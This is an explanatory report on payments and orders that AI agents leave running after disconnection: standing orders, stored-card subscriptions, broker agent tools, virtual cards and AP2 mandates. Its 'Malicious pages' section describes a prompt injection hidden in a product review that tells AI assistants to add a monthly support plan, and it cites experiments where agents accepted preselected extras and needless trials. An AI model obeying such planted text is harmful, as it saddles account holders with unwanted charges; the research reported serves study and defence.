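The permanent rules for open banking have been delayed. When the UK Payments Initiative launched, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expected to consult on a long-term framework by the end of 2026, as it said in *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative*. By November, the consultation had moved to the first quarter of 2027 and the final policy to the third, according to The Legal 500's *Insights From The Regulators* (2026). The Treasury also plans to make banks accept VRP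 mandates from regulated third parties, the law firm Linklaters reports in *UK to future-proof payment services*. An agent could then arrange a mandate through more companies.

### What ends them when nobody acts

| Instrument | End date | Disuse | Failed payments | Closing the account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing order | Ends it, if the customer set one | Doesn't arise, because the bank pays on every due date | The bank's own terms may let it cancel | Ends it |
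| Scheduled transfer | Ends after its one date | Doesn't arise | Usually ends at the first refusal | Ends it |
| UK direct debit | The mandate normally has none | The bank can cancel after 24 months or more | The supplier may give up, but the mandate can remain | Stops the collections, though not the debt |
| VRP | Ends it, if the consent has one | Doesn't end it | The consent remains | Stops the payments |

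If the agent set no end date for (c), it will keep moving £200 a month for as long as the account is open and has enough money. The money goes to the account holder's own savings, so the most likely harm is that the current account runs short when another payment is due.

When a customer switches banks rather than just closing an account, the UK's Current Account Switch Service moves their payments to the new bank within seven working days of an agreed date. Bacs redirects direct debit requests that still go to the old account, and suppliers have three working days to act on a notice of the new account details. An account holder who switched banks to make a clean start would therefore still have their electricity direct debit at the new bank.

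## Why do recurring card payments continue?

Instruction (e), the free trial that becomes a £30 subscription, is the only one of the six the agent left that uses a payment card. The merchant starts each payment, so the bank that issued the card (the issuer) has no list of future payments.

### From one approval to a series of charges

Visa's *Improving Authorization Management for Transactions with Stored Credentials* (2017), a guide for merchants and issuers, defines a stored credential as card details, or a substitute for them, that a merchant keeps for future transactions. In the guide, every series of charges to a stored card starts with a transaction in which the customer takes part, such as an online checkout. The merchant shows its terms, gets the customer's agreement and asks the issuer to approve the first payment. The request includes a code showing that the merchant is storing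 the card for recurring charges. If nothing is due yet, the merchant instead sends an account verification, which checks the card without taking money. If the issuer declines either request, the merchant may not use the stored details.

Each later charge is a merchant-initiated transaction. On the billing date, the merchant's system sends the issuer an amount, codes that mark the charge as recurring and the card as stored, and a reference to the original transaction. The merchant can't check the cardholder's identity then, because the cardholder isn't present. In the European Economic Area, online payments often need "strong customer authentication", such as approval in a banking app. According to *Stored Credentials*, a guide from the payment software company Spreedly, merchant-initiated charges fall outside that requirement if the customer passed the check at the start.

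Merchant Risk Council's *Boosting Authorization Success* explains that the codes show the issuer who started the charge, why the merchant is charging again and which original approval the charge relies on. Issuers use the reference to that approval to confirm that the charge belongs to an approved series, according to *Credential on file (COF) / Merchant initiated transactions (MIT)*, a guide from the payment company NomuPay. But this information doesn't show whether anybody still uses the service. The issuer doesn't normally have the terms of the agreement either, because the merchant keeps the agreement and supplies it on request.

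The merchant sets the date and amount within those terms, which must give the price or explain how the merchant will calculate it. In Europe, Visa requires seven business days' notice of a change in the date or amount of a recurring charge. Recurring charges can be up to a year apart, so an annual plan an agent bought in March may not appear on a statement again until the following March.

Some charges have no schedule, such as Visa's example of an automatic top-up, which the merchant takes when a prepaid balance runs low. Suppose an agent opened an account with a data supplier and agreed to a £50 top-up whenever the credit fell below £10. The top-ups would stop soon after the agent did, unless another program used the same account. They would then continue at a rate that depended on how much data that program used.

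### Why a new card may not stop the charges

Recurring payments can continue after a card is replaced because card networks run account-updater services that pass the new details to merchants. Issuers send changes to Visa Account Updater, merchants request them before billing, and Visa returns the new number or expiry date. The service covers replacements for lost and stolen cards as well as routine renewals. Through Mastercard's version, Automatic Billing Updater, a merchant can ask to be notified whenever a customer's stored card changes. Mastercard (2025) tells cardholders in a privacy notice that they do not need to take any further action.

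Issuers have different policies on lost and stolen cards. Georgia's Own, a US credit union, sends participating merchants the new details after a loss or theft. BECU, another US credit union, leaves those cards out of the updates for security reasons, according to its *Visa Account Updater*. If a card is stolen, the same £30 subscription could therefore continue at Georgia's Own and stop at BECU. Both let customers opt out of the updates. American Banker's *Fraud charges hit replacement cards, frustrating consumers* reports complaints from cardholders who found unauthorised charges on their new cards. Customer support staff often told them that an updater had sent the details to a merchant.

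*Mastercard Automatic Billing Updater FAQs*, a help page from the US bank FSB, explains that only participating merchants receive updates and that they choose how often to check. This may be why card expiry still ends many of JustGiving's repeat donations.

A network token is a substitute card number that the card network issues, often for use by one merchant only. The network records which card the token stands for, and when the issuer replaces the card, the network can link the same token to the new one. The merchant can then keep charging the token without updating anything.

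Merchants also have a growing financial reason to keep stored card details up to date. According to *Upcoming Billing Change*, a notice from the payment processor TabaPay, Mastercard introduced a $0.09 fee in the US in April 2026 for each recurring charge to outdated card details, if the new ones had been available for at least ten days. From April 2027, Visa will include unlimited use of its updater in a bundled fee, according to PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026). Subscription Insider's *Card-Network Changes Tie More Costs to Payment Setup* reports that Mastercard will also revise its European and UK prices for charges to stored cards without tokens in January 2027. As a result, getting a new card will probably end fewer forgotten subscriptions.

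### What a virtual card can limit

A virtual card is a card number, usually without a plastic card. The issuer may let the customer set a spending cap or an end date for it. Robinhood's customers can give their agents one. The issuer applies the limits when a merchant asks it to authorise a charge, before the merchant collects the money. If the agent had used a virtual card for (e), the result would depend on the type of limit.

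| Limit on the card | What the issuer should decline | What may still go through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £20 per charge | The £30 charge on 8 April, and any later attempt | The sign-up check for £0, and other charges of up to £20 |
| £50 a month | Any charge that takes the month's total above £50 | The £30 subscription, every month |
| End date of 31 March | Charges that the merchant requests from 1 April | A charge that the issuer approved in March but the merchant collects in April |

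An end date works only if the issuer enforces it. TabaPay, writing about cards in general, notes that some issuers temporarily approve recurring charges to outdated card details to avoid inconveniencing the cardholder. A virtual-card issuer may be stricter. A merchant can also sometimes submit a charge for collection without first asking for authorisation, so the issuer can't apply the cap beforehand.

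A declined charge doesn't cancel the subscription. The merchant may suspend the service or claim the money under the contract. If the merchant has already supplied the service, Visa lets it resubmit a charge that the issuer declined for lack of funds. If a monthly cap caused the refusal, another attempt could succeed once the cap resets.

### Free trials

A free trial is the hardest case because the customer gives permission before paying anything. When the agent signed up on 25 March, the merchant only needed to verify the account with a £0 check, which a spending cap can't block.

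Card networks try to make the commitment visible at sign-up. Mastercard's *Subscription Recurring Payments and Negative Option Billing Merchants* requires merchants to show the length of the trial and the later price when they ask for the card details. A link to the terms isn't enough, nor is text that the customer has to scroll down to see. Visa's *Reminder and Clarification* (2020) requires the customer to accept the payment terms separately from the general terms. These rules do little for an account holder who never sees the page because an agent filled it in.

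The merchant must also send a reminder. Visa's *Trial Subscription Updates* requires it at least seven days before the first charge, so by 1 April in the example. TD's *Payment Card Network updates for subscription*, a bank's summary of Mastercard's rules, says three to seven days before the trial ends, which is 1 to 5 April. On a Mastercard, the reminder would therefore arrive only after the account holder had disconnected the agent. Like a direct debit notice, it might go to a mailbox that only the agent read.

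Mastercard and Visa require less notice for trials of seven days or less. Mastercard requires no reminder, and Visa lets the merchant put the details in the sign-up confirmation.

Whether a customer's silence after a free trial counts as agreement to pay depends partly on the product. Mastercard's *Increasing Transparency for Recurring Transactions* (2022) lists a fresh opt-in after the trial as a requirement for physical goods only. If an agent signed up for a trial of vitamin pills, the merchant would need a second approval before charging, which it would not need for a software tool.

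Visa requires a label such as "end trial" on the first charge after the trial, but not on later ones. Mastercard recommends a receipt for each charge but requires one only from merchants with persistently high levels of disputes or fraud. It requires a reminder before each charge only if the merchant bills every six months or less often. A monthly subscription can therefore continue after April without another message to the account holder.

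### Evidence on forgotten subscriptions

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used card replacements to estimate how many people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer value. A subscription normally continues if the customer does nothing, but after a card replacement it typically ended unless the customer entered the new details. If everyone had been reviewing their subscriptions each month, a new card should have made little difference to how many subscriptions ended.

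The economists used transaction records from a large US card network for August 2017 to December 2021. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large monthly services, which they had agreed not to name. The subscribers' cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. On average, the share of original subscribers still paying fell by 8 percentage points a month in the two months around a replacement and by 2 points in other months. Subscribers' grocery and petrol purchases recovered almost completely, so they hadn't simply moved their spending to another card.

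To estimate the effect on revenue, Einav and colleagues modelled each subscriber's monthly benefit from the service, minus its price, as

v(t) = ρ·v(t−1) + ε(t)

where ρ measures how much of last month's value carries over and ε is a random change. Subscribers start with a positive v. Each month they review the subscription with probability λ, and cancel if v has fallen below zero. In the month of a card replacement, λ is 1. A low λ produces few cancellations in ordinary months and a sudden drop when the card changes, which is how the economists could estimate it from the records. They then simulated ten years of payments with the estimated λ and again with everyone reviewing every month.

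In a second model, customers always pay attention, but cancelling takes effort. After a card replacement, renewing takes effort instead. The last two columns below show how much inertia adds to revenue under each model.

| Service | Monthly fall at card replacement, in points | In other months | Extra revenue, inattention | Extra revenue, effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 2 | 110% | 149% |
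| B | 12 | 3 | 230% | 259% |
| C | 5 | 3 | 51% | 69% |
| D | 8 | 1 | 59% | 92% |
| E | 5 | 2 | 40% | 56% |
| F | 9 | 1 | 87% | 104% |
| G | 5 | 3 | 14% | 17% |
| H | 5 | 1 | 41% | 54% |
| I | 15 | 1 | 116% | 213% |
| J | 7 | 4 | 125% | 190% |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 87% | 120% |

Under the inattention model, the average subscription to service B lasts 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 months if customers reviewed it every month. Service I lost more subscribers when cards changed, but the estimated effect of inattention on its revenue is smaller, partly because about a quarter of its customers would have stayed for the full ten years anyway.

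The fall when cards are replaced is strong evidence of inertia, but the revenue figures depend more on the models. Einav and colleagues hold prices and the initial group of subscribers fixed, and say the effect could be smaller if these changed. About 20% of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back within the 25 months studied, so some lapses may have been accidental. The records also don't distinguish inattention from the effort of cancelling. The economists think inattention probably matters more, but call the evidence circumstantial. Strulov-Shlain, in *Discussion*, praises the design and agrees that many subscribers are inert, but finds it unclear how harmful this is without knowing why they don't cancel.

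Account updaters also complicate the estimates, because they send a customer's new card details to the merchant automatically, so the customer doesn't have to decide whether to keep the subscription. When the economists assumed that only half of customers reviewed the subscription when their card was replaced, the average extra revenue under the inattention model rose from 87% to 208%.

The study didn't cover AI agents, so applying it to (e) is an inference. Its model starts with people who wanted the subscription when they signed up. If the agent needed the trial only for a task in March, an attentive account holder would cancel before 8 April and pay nothing, so every £30 charge would come from inertia.

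The average λ, the chance of a review each month, is 0.18 across the ten services. At that rate, the first review takes an average of 1/0.18, or about 5.6 months, to happen, which would cost the account holder about £170. The cost would be £60 at service G's rate and about £670 at service I's.

An account holder may take longer to cancel a subscription that an agent chose, because they have no memory of signing up. Einav and colleagues cite a newspaper experiment in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, which suggests that people partly foresee their own inertia. An agent may not allow for the account holder's inertia, and so may sign up where the account holder would have held back. On the other hand, an unfamiliar merchant's name on a card statement may attract attention sooner than a familiar one.

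## What can AI agents set up, and what remains when they are disconnected?

By late 2026, US companies were selling products that let an agent create three of the six leftovers in the example. An agent could place the two trading orders, (a) and (b), through a broker's connection for agents, and start the free trial, (e), with a virtual card for agents. These products list no tool for setting up a standing order, a direct debit or a dated bank transfer. An agent that can operate a web browser could still set those up on a bank's website or a supplier's sign-up page, if the account holder had given it the necessary details.

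Robinhood has published the most about how many people use such products. Robinhood (2026) announced on 29 September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents since May, and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account per day, most of them probably price checks and other lookups. A later guide from Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the companies it features, gives Robinhood's figures as about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trades, or about $8,000 per customer. The Information reports that some customers run different agents in competition to see which does best. They will probably disconnect the losing agents, which may still have orders open.

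### Outside agents connected to a broker

Robinhood's connection for outside agents uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs use other companies' services. The customer adds a link to an AI platform such as Claude or ChatGPT, logs in to Robinhood and opens a separate account for the agent. The agent can then read the details of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers and order history, but it can trade only in the separate one.

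The separate account limits what a forgotten order can spend. If the account holder puts £5,000 into it, order (a) can use £4,000 of that but can't draw on their other savings. Robinhood lists no tool for moving money, so the agent can't top up its own account.

At first, the connection covered only shares. According to Finder, Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency, but agents can't place options orders with more than one part, or transfer, stake or lend cryptocurrency.

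An agent at Robinhood can probably place a GTC order. Robinhood lets agents use "the different available order types", and its *Order types*, a help page for all customers, allows GTC for every type of share order except market orders, which last only for the day. Neither page confirms that an agent can choose GTC. A GTC options order stays open for up to 90 days, according to Robinhood's *Placing an options trade*.

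Robinhood doesn't support bracket orders for shares, so an agent can't attach a protective stop to a purchase when submitting it. It has to wait until the purchase fills and then place the stop. Suppose the agent planned to do this with order (a), but the account holder disconnected the agent on 31 March. If the price fell to £80 in May, the broker would still buy the 50 shares, but the agent couldn't place the stop that was meant to limit the loss.

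Some Robinhood customers who use outside agents can't yet require their own approval for each order. Finder reports that Robinhood is still introducing the setting for these accounts. Without it, whether the agent asks first depends on the customer's instructions.

Robinhood may not notify the account holder about a waiting order. At the launch, it promised a notification whenever the agent makes a trade, but an order still waiting for a price of £80 hasn't traded. The first notification could come when the order fills. Until then, the account holder should be able to find the order in the account's activity list.

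Webull, another US broker, also lets customers connect their own agent. According to Webull's developer guide, customers log in with a password and a separate trading password, then choose which accounts to authorise. The service is open to all Webull's US clients and can place and manage orders and read the order history, according to Finance Magnates' *Webull Lets US Retail Traders Place Trades via Natural Language*. Finder reports that it can also trade futures and event contracts (bets on whether something will happen), which Robinhood's agents can't yet do.

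Another Webull connector, listed in the software directory Glama and apparently written by an outside developer, offers both day and GTC orders. This suggests that Webull accepts GTC orders from outside software, though Webull's own connector may offer fewer choices.

The outside developer's connector also has a safety switch that keeps live trading off by default. The tools for previewing, placing and cancelling orders exist only while live trading is on, so an account holder who switched it off would also stop the agent from cancelling orders it had already placed.

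The official connector for Public, a third US broker, avoids open-ended orders. Glama's *place_order* lists two choices, a day order, which is the default, and a good-til-date order. If an agent doesn't specify a duration, the order expires at the market close, and any longer order needs an end date. A check before each order is suggested but optional.

### Agents inside the broker's own app

Robinhood Agents, which the broker announced on 29 September, run inside its app, so the customer doesn't have to connect anything. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account and picks a language model. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

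According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers must approve each trade by default but can turn this requirement off. Approval lets the account holder reject an order, but it doesn't make an accepted order expire any sooner. Someone who approved order (a) on 10 March could easily have forgotten it by May.

Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, in which an agent repeats a strategy around the clock or on a schedule. The company describes a Loop as a "standing, ongoing instruction", but it needs a working agent for each run, whereas a GTC order stays open without one. A Loop could leave many GTC orders behind. Suppose it places a new £200 GTC order every morning to buy a share at 5% below the market price, without checking whether earlier orders are still open. After 20 mornings in which nothing fills, the account has 20 open orders totalling £4,000. Turning off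 the Loop stops new orders but leaves those 20 open.

The same Robinhood announcement introduced Agent Apps, paid data services that a customer can add to an agent. Each starts with a one-month free trial. The nine with published prices cost between $5 and $30 a month, and a customer who tried all nine and cancelled none would pay $103 a month once the trials ended. The announcement doesn't cover what happens to these subscriptions when the customer deletes the agent that used them.

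According to *Agents*, Public's help page, Public's built-in agents can place, edit and cancel orders for shares, options and cryptocurrency, and can move money between the customer's own Public accounts. The customer describes the task, reads a plan in plain English and activates it. The agent then runs even when the app is closed, and Public notifies the customer whenever the agent places a transaction, moves money or hits an error.

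If the account holder asked a Public agent to move £200 into a savings account each month, deleting the agent would end the transfers. The agent has to be running to start each one, whereas the bank starts the payments under the standing order in (c).

SoFi also keeps its AI inside its own app. According to Finder, SoFi's Composer tool carries out fixed strategies that the customer has reviewed, so it has less freedom to place an order the customer didn't expect.

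| | Robinhood, outside agent | Robinhood Agents, in the app | Public's agents, in the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it can trade | Shares, single-part options, cryptocurrency | Trades in a dedicated account | Shares, options including multi-part orders, cryptocurrency |
| GTC orders | Probably | Probably | Not stated |
| Moving cash | No tool listed | No tool listed | Between the customer's own Public accounts |
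| Approval | Depends on the customer's instructions; a setting is being introduced | Each trade, by default | The plan, before activation |
| Off control | Disconnect | Disable the agent, or pause its schedule | Pause or delete |

### What happens to open orders

Robinhood's clearest statement about open orders is in the employee test terms for its built-in agent, which keep the customer bound by any order Robinhood has already received. This also applies if the customer only pauses or deletes a scheduled task, or turns approvals on, and Robinhood accepts no obligation to cancel the order. Unless the main customer agreement provides another remedy, a dissatisfied tester's only remedy is to stop using the agent, which would leave the orders in place.

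These terms don't establish what rule applies to customers. Robinhood marked them as pre-release, reserved the right to change the product without notice, and limited them to its own agent. In early November 2026, Robinhood's *Disclosure Library*, its public list of legal documents, had no separate agreement for trading agents. It did include a main brokerage agreement dated 30 September, the day after the company announced Robinhood Agents. That agreement is the natural place to look for a customer rule, because it overrides the test terms if they conflict.

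Robinhood presents the disconnect button as a way to pause an outside agent's trading, but doesn't promise that it cancels open orders. Those orders very likely stay open, since they are in an ordinary brokerage account in the customer's name and Robinhood holds the customer responsible for them. Robinhood also recommends disconnecting and reconnecting to fix connection problems. If disconnecting cancelled every open order, customers who followed that advice would lose any protective stop orders.

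Public's help page also doesn't explain what happens to orders an agent has already placed when the user pauses or deletes it. Pausing stops the agent from running but keeps its set-up, while deleting removes it entirely. Both take effect at once. An edit to the agent takes effect on its next run, which suggests that orders from earlier runs stay as they were.

Public also allows several agents to work on the same holding. Suppose one agent places stop (b), the account holder deletes that agent, and a second agent later sells the shares. The second agent may have no record of the stop, so it may not cancel it.

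If a broker's instructions for disconnecting an agent don't mention its orders, it is safer to assume the orders are still live. Checking the list of open orders takes a minute, while wrongly assuming they were cancelled could leave the account holder with a £4,000 purchase.

### Cards for agents

Robinhood's agent credit card is a virtual card with its own number, linked to the customer's main card. The agent can read the card's number, settings and spending history. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* explains that the agent uses its own software to find the product and reach the merchant's checkout, then fetches the card number and enters it.

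The customer can approve each purchase in an app or let the agent buy without asking, in which case the customer must set a monthly limit. The customer can also ask to be notified of purchases above a set amount, as Fortune (2026) reported at the launch.

A monthly limit can let a forgotten subscription through every month, so an end date would be more useful here. According to Upgraded Points, a site about card rewards, Robinhood lets customers set a date for its standard virtual cards to cancel automatically and limit the size of single transactions. For the agent card, Robinhood describes only approvals and monthly limits.

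Disconnecting the agent from Robinhood stops it from fetching the card number again, but the merchant may have stored the number at checkout, and the agent may have kept a copy in its own records. An outside agent can keep running after it is disconnected, so if it still has the number, it could try to enter it at another checkout.

| What the account holder does | New purchases by the agent | The £30 subscription already on the card |
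| --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnects the agent | It can't fetch the number again, but a saved copy might work | Continues |
| Turns on approval for each purchase | Each one needs approval | Unclear, because the merchant starts the charge |
| Sets the monthly limit below £30 | Only small purchases go through | The issuer should decline the charge |
| Deletes the virtual card | A saved copy should no longer work | The charge should fail, but the contract may continue |

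Whether the approval setting applies at sign-up is similarly uncertain. Robinhood asks the customer to approve a purchase before the agent makes it, but the free trial in (e) begins with a check for £0. If Robinhood doesn't count that check as a purchase, the agent could start the trial without the customer being asked to approve it.

Other companies have similar products. Fortune reports that the payment firms Stripe and Ramp provide virtual cards for agents, and that Visa and Mastercard have introduced related processing and security services.

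### How AP2 limits a purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties each payment to one particular purchase, whereas a card number can work at many merchants. Version 0.2, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed digital records called mandates, which are different from direct debit mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific items, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them.

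A closed mandate covers one finished checkout, with its exact items and price. An open mandate contains only the conditions that a future checkout must meet. An account holder who is present can review the finished checkout and approve the closed mandates directly, so the agent doesn't need open ones.

Open mandates are for purchases the agent will make while the account holder is away. Suppose the account holder wants a train ticket for no more than £60, and the tickets go on sale on 2 April. The purchase would work like this:

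1. The agent drafts open checkout and payment mandates with the account holder's conditions.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that no language model controls, shows the conditions to the account holder and obtains a signature. The signed mandates also contain the agent's public key, which others can use to check the agent's signature.
3. On 2 April the agent chooses a ticket at £52, and the merchant sends it a signed record of the checkout.
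4. The agent completes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its private key, which only it should have. The mandates include a hash, a short code calculated from the checkout record. If anyone changed the price afterwards, the code would no longer match.
5. The company that supplies the payment details, called the credential provider, receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures and conditions, then gives the agent a credential for the payment.
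6. The agent passes this credential and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks that the hash and conditions match, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout. Signed receipts then go back to the agent and the other parties.

If the account holder disconnects the agent on 31 March, the open mandates already exist but the ticket hasn't been bought. Buying it would still require a checkout and the agent's signature. In this respect an open mandate is safer to leave behind than a GTC order, which needs nothing more from the agent.

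The remaining risk is that a copy of the agent, still running with the private key and the mandates, could buy the ticket after the account holder thought they had stopped it. AP2 therefore recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. If the mandates for this ticket expired at the end of 2 April, they would be usable for two days after the disconnection, compared with three months if they expired at the end of June. With the earlier expiry, however, a one-day delay to the ticket sale would mean the account holder had to approve new mandates.

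Expiry matters more because the main specification has no procedure for withdrawing an open mandate early. It leaves the general rules on authorising agents to a companion document. The advice on expiry is only a recommendation, so a developer can follow AP2 and still choose a long period.

AP2 also tries to stop an agent from using the same open mandate twice. After presenting one, the agent must not present another until it has received a rejection. Without this rule, an agent allowed to spend £60 on a ticket could buy one from each of three merchants and spend up to £180. But the rule depends on the agent following it, and the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. The protection will be stronger if the credential provider also records the mandates it has accepted.

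A monthly purchase would therefore need either a new open mandate each time or a condition written for repeat purchases. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of condition, provided they define the data and how to check it.

Some records can become unavailable when an agent is disconnected. The checkout mandate and its receipt, which show what the agent bought, may be available only from the agent and the merchant. Version 0.2 does not cover automatic retrieval of the mandate. After a disconnection, the account holder may have to ask the merchant for these records, which requires knowing which merchant the agent used.

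### Repeat purchases and subscriptions

An agent can arrange a regular supply of something through repeat purchases or a subscription, which look almost the same until the agent stops. If the account holder wants a bag of coffee every two weeks, the agent could buy a £15 bag each time or sign up to the merchant's subscription at £13 a bag.

If the agent makes each purchase itself, it also runs the schedule. After the disconnection on 31 March, it can't fetch the card number for another checkout or sign another AP2 mandate, so the coffee orders stop unless it has kept a usable copy of the card number or its signing key.

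With the subscription, the merchant starts each later charge, as in (e), so the coffee and the £13 payments continue in April.

AP2 doesn't remove this difference. It can prove that the agent had permission to complete a checkout, but the merchant and the shopping system determine what the checkout contains. An account holder who doesn't want it to include an agreement to monthly charges has to set conditions that rule this out in advance. A condition that limits only the price might let through a free trial that leads to monthly charges, because the trial costs £0 on the day.

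An agent looking for the lowest price has a reason to choose the subscription, because 26 bags a year cost £338 by subscription and £390 bought one at a time, a saving of £52. If the account holder takes eight weeks to notice after the agent is disconnected, four unwanted bags will have cost £52, which cancels the year's saving.

Separate purchases have the opposite weakness, because they stop when the agent is disconnected even if the account holder still needs them. If the agent had been paying council tax, a UK local property tax, by making a new payment each month, disconnecting it would leave nothing to cancel, but the next instalment would go unpaid.

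The March card statement may not show which method the agent chose, because both produce regular payments to the same coffee merchant and differ only in price. The issuer can usually tell them apart by the codes on a merchant-initiated charge, but the account holder may have to look for a subscription in the merchant's account pages, using a login the agent created.

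## How do agents come to leave unwanted orders and payments?

The coffee subscription was a sensible purchase that later became unwanted. Agents can also leave unwanted instructions because a website deceived them, because their software failed partway through a task, or because one session had no information about what another had done. The cause affects how easy the instruction is to trace. An agent that chose a subscription deliberately has probably recorded it, while one that crashed while placing an order may have no record of it.

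### The reason for the instruction passes

Suppose the £1,500 transfer (f), set up correctly in March, is the balance on a holiday cottage. The cottage floods in April and the account holder cancels the booking, but nobody cancels the transfer, so the money leaves the account on 1 June.

Sometimes the agent plans the cancellation from the start. Suppose it places buy order (a) knowing that the company will publish its results on 21 April, and schedules itself to withdraw the order the day before. The broker holds the order, but only the agent's schedule includes the withdrawal. Disconnecting the agent on 31 March prevents the withdrawal but leaves the order open, so it could still fill after the results come out, which the agent meant to avoid. A good-til-date order ending on 20 April would have expired without any action by the agent.

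### Recurring plans at checkout

An agent looking for the lowest price may choose a subscription even for something the account holder needs only once. If a publisher sells an industry report for £25 or includes it in a plan at £12 a month, the plan is cheaper in the first month but has cost £36 by the third charge.

A recurring charge can also be the default. "Dark patterns" are web designs meant to steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box that adds a subscription. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection networks in other countries, in which nearly 76% of the sites and apps used at least one possible dark pattern.

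Three experiments published in 2025 tested how agents respond to many kinds of deceptive design, but only the results for preselected extras, hidden costs and hidden subscriptions are relevant to leftover payments.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 600 tasks on artificial websites. Of these, 90 used "sneaking", meaning items that appear in the basket automatically, preselected extras and hidden fees. Six agents attempted each task ten times. The trick worked in 50.0% to 86.2% of attempts, depending on the agent, compared with 54.5% for human participants. The agents made none of these errors on versions of the sites without tricks, so the tricks caused them. In one common failure, the site added a donation to the basket, and the agent neither removed it nor mentioned it in its reasoning.

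The artificial sites may have been harder than real ones. On archived copies of real pages, sneaking worked on people only 31.2% of the time. Cuvin and colleagues also added a warning about dark patterns to the agents' instructions, but this helped mainly against false urgency and claims about what other customers were doing.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) added dark patterns to 55 live consumer websites by altering the pages in the browser. They tested five agents and 29 people on a set of 313 tasks, telling the people only that it was a simulated shopping study. One altered page had a preselected add-on at $99.99 a year next to an option to decline. The agents left preselected options in place 63.3% to 86.7% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the people. The differences between agents and people were not statistically significant, and the percentages imply only about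 30 scored attempts per agent.

Guo and colleagues also tested "hidden information", a category that combines hidden costs with hidden subscriptions. They counted a failure if the agent or person didn't open the hidden text. This is weaker evidence, because an agent that misses a note about a fee hasn't necessarily agreed to a subscription.

Ersoy and colleagues ran six agents on the same language model, GPT-4o. Their sneaking category contained two tricks: a warranty that the shop slipped into the basket, and a pop-up on a news site for a free trial that the reader didn't need. The tricks worked 33.9% of the time overall, from 0% for one agent to 74.1% for another.

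| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Falling for automatic, preselected or hidden extras | 50.0% to 86.2% | 54.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | Leaving a preselected option in place | 63.3% to 86.7% | 55.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | Never opening hidden information | 85.3% to 91.7% | 82.4% |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Buying the warranty or accepting the needless trial | 0% to 74.1% | Not tested |

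An agent can have a low rate because it often fails to finish its tasks, not because it is careful. The agent with the 0% rate completed fewer than a third of its tasks even on sites without dark patterns, and the warranty counted only if the agent reached the checkout. Ersoy and colleagues found the same pattern with a pop-up much like the free trial in (e). It offered a premium trial that would later charge the stored card, with a prominent button to continue and the option to refuse hidden behind "more options". In the scenario they examined most closely, three of the six agents accepted the trial at least some of the time. The other three never accepted it but consistently failed to complete the task. Making agents better at finishing purchases could therefore lead to more unwanted subscriptions, unless they also get better at checking what is in the basket.

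These percentages don't apply to ordinary shopping, because the researchers deliberately exposed the agents to tricks. If one checkout in ten had a preselected subscription and an agent accepted 70% of them, 7% of its purchases would include one. The experiments also don't give an overall rate for subscriptions alone, since they count both a one-off warranty and an annual add-on as failures. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may perform differently.

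### Malicious pages

Dark patterns are aimed at people, but they also work on agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text on a page hoping that an agent will treat it as an instruction.

Suppose an agent comparing printers reads a customer review containing text, invisible to people, that tells AI assistants to add a support plan at £9.99 a month to any order. If the agent obeys, the merchant stores the card and makes all the later charges without involving the agent, so the attacker has to deceive it only once.

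A small recurring charge may also avoid a control that would catch a larger one. If the account holder requires approval for payments above £50, a single charge of £120 would need approval, but twelve charges of £9.99, which total almost the same amount, would not.

Ersoy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few real-world attacks of this kind on web agents had been documented, while dark patterns were already widespread. This suggests that an agent was more likely to pick up an unwanted subscription from an ordinary shop than from an attacker.

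### Retries that create duplicates

An agent is setting up the £200 standing order (c) on the bank's website. It presses "confirm", and the page hangs. After 30 seconds the agent reloads the page, fills in the form again and gets a confirmation. But the bank had also accepted the first request, so £400 now moves to savings every month.

When a request to set up a standing order times out, the agent knows only that no answer arrived. If the request was lost on its way to the bank, the agent should send it again. But if the bank accepted the request and the reply was lost, sending it again creates a duplicate. The agent can't tell which happened without checking the bank's list of standing orders.

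Duplicates are easy to overlook because each one looks like something the account holder wanted. Someone who remembers asking for a £200 standing order to savings may recognise the first entry in the list and stop reading.

### A crash between acceptance and record

A crash can produce the same duplicate or leave an order the agent doesn't know about. Suppose the agent places order (a), to buy 50 shares at £80, on the morning of 10 March.

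| Time | What happens | Orders at the broker | Agent's log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | The agent notes its plan and sends the order | None yet | A plan to buy 50 shares |
| 10:00:01 | The broker accepts the order and numbers it 7001 | One | The plan only |
| 10:00:02 | The agent crashes before it can save the number | One | The plan only |
| 10:05:00 | Another program restarts the agent, which reads its log | One | The plan only |
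| 10:05:10 | The agent sends the order again, and the broker numbers it 7002 | Two | Order 7002 |

If the price falls to £80, the account could buy 100 shares for £8,000. If the agent cancels the order recorded in its log, only order 7002 is removed, and order 7001 stays live.

A unique request identifier, a code that the agent creates for one order, saves in its log and sends with the request, prevents the duplicate. In payment software, this code is often called an idempotency key, because an "idempotent" request has the same effect however many times it is sent. Suppose the agent saved the code A17 before it first sent the order. At 10:05:10 it sends the order again with the same code. The broker already has an order with that code, so it replies with that order's number, 7001, instead of creating another order. The agent can now record the number.

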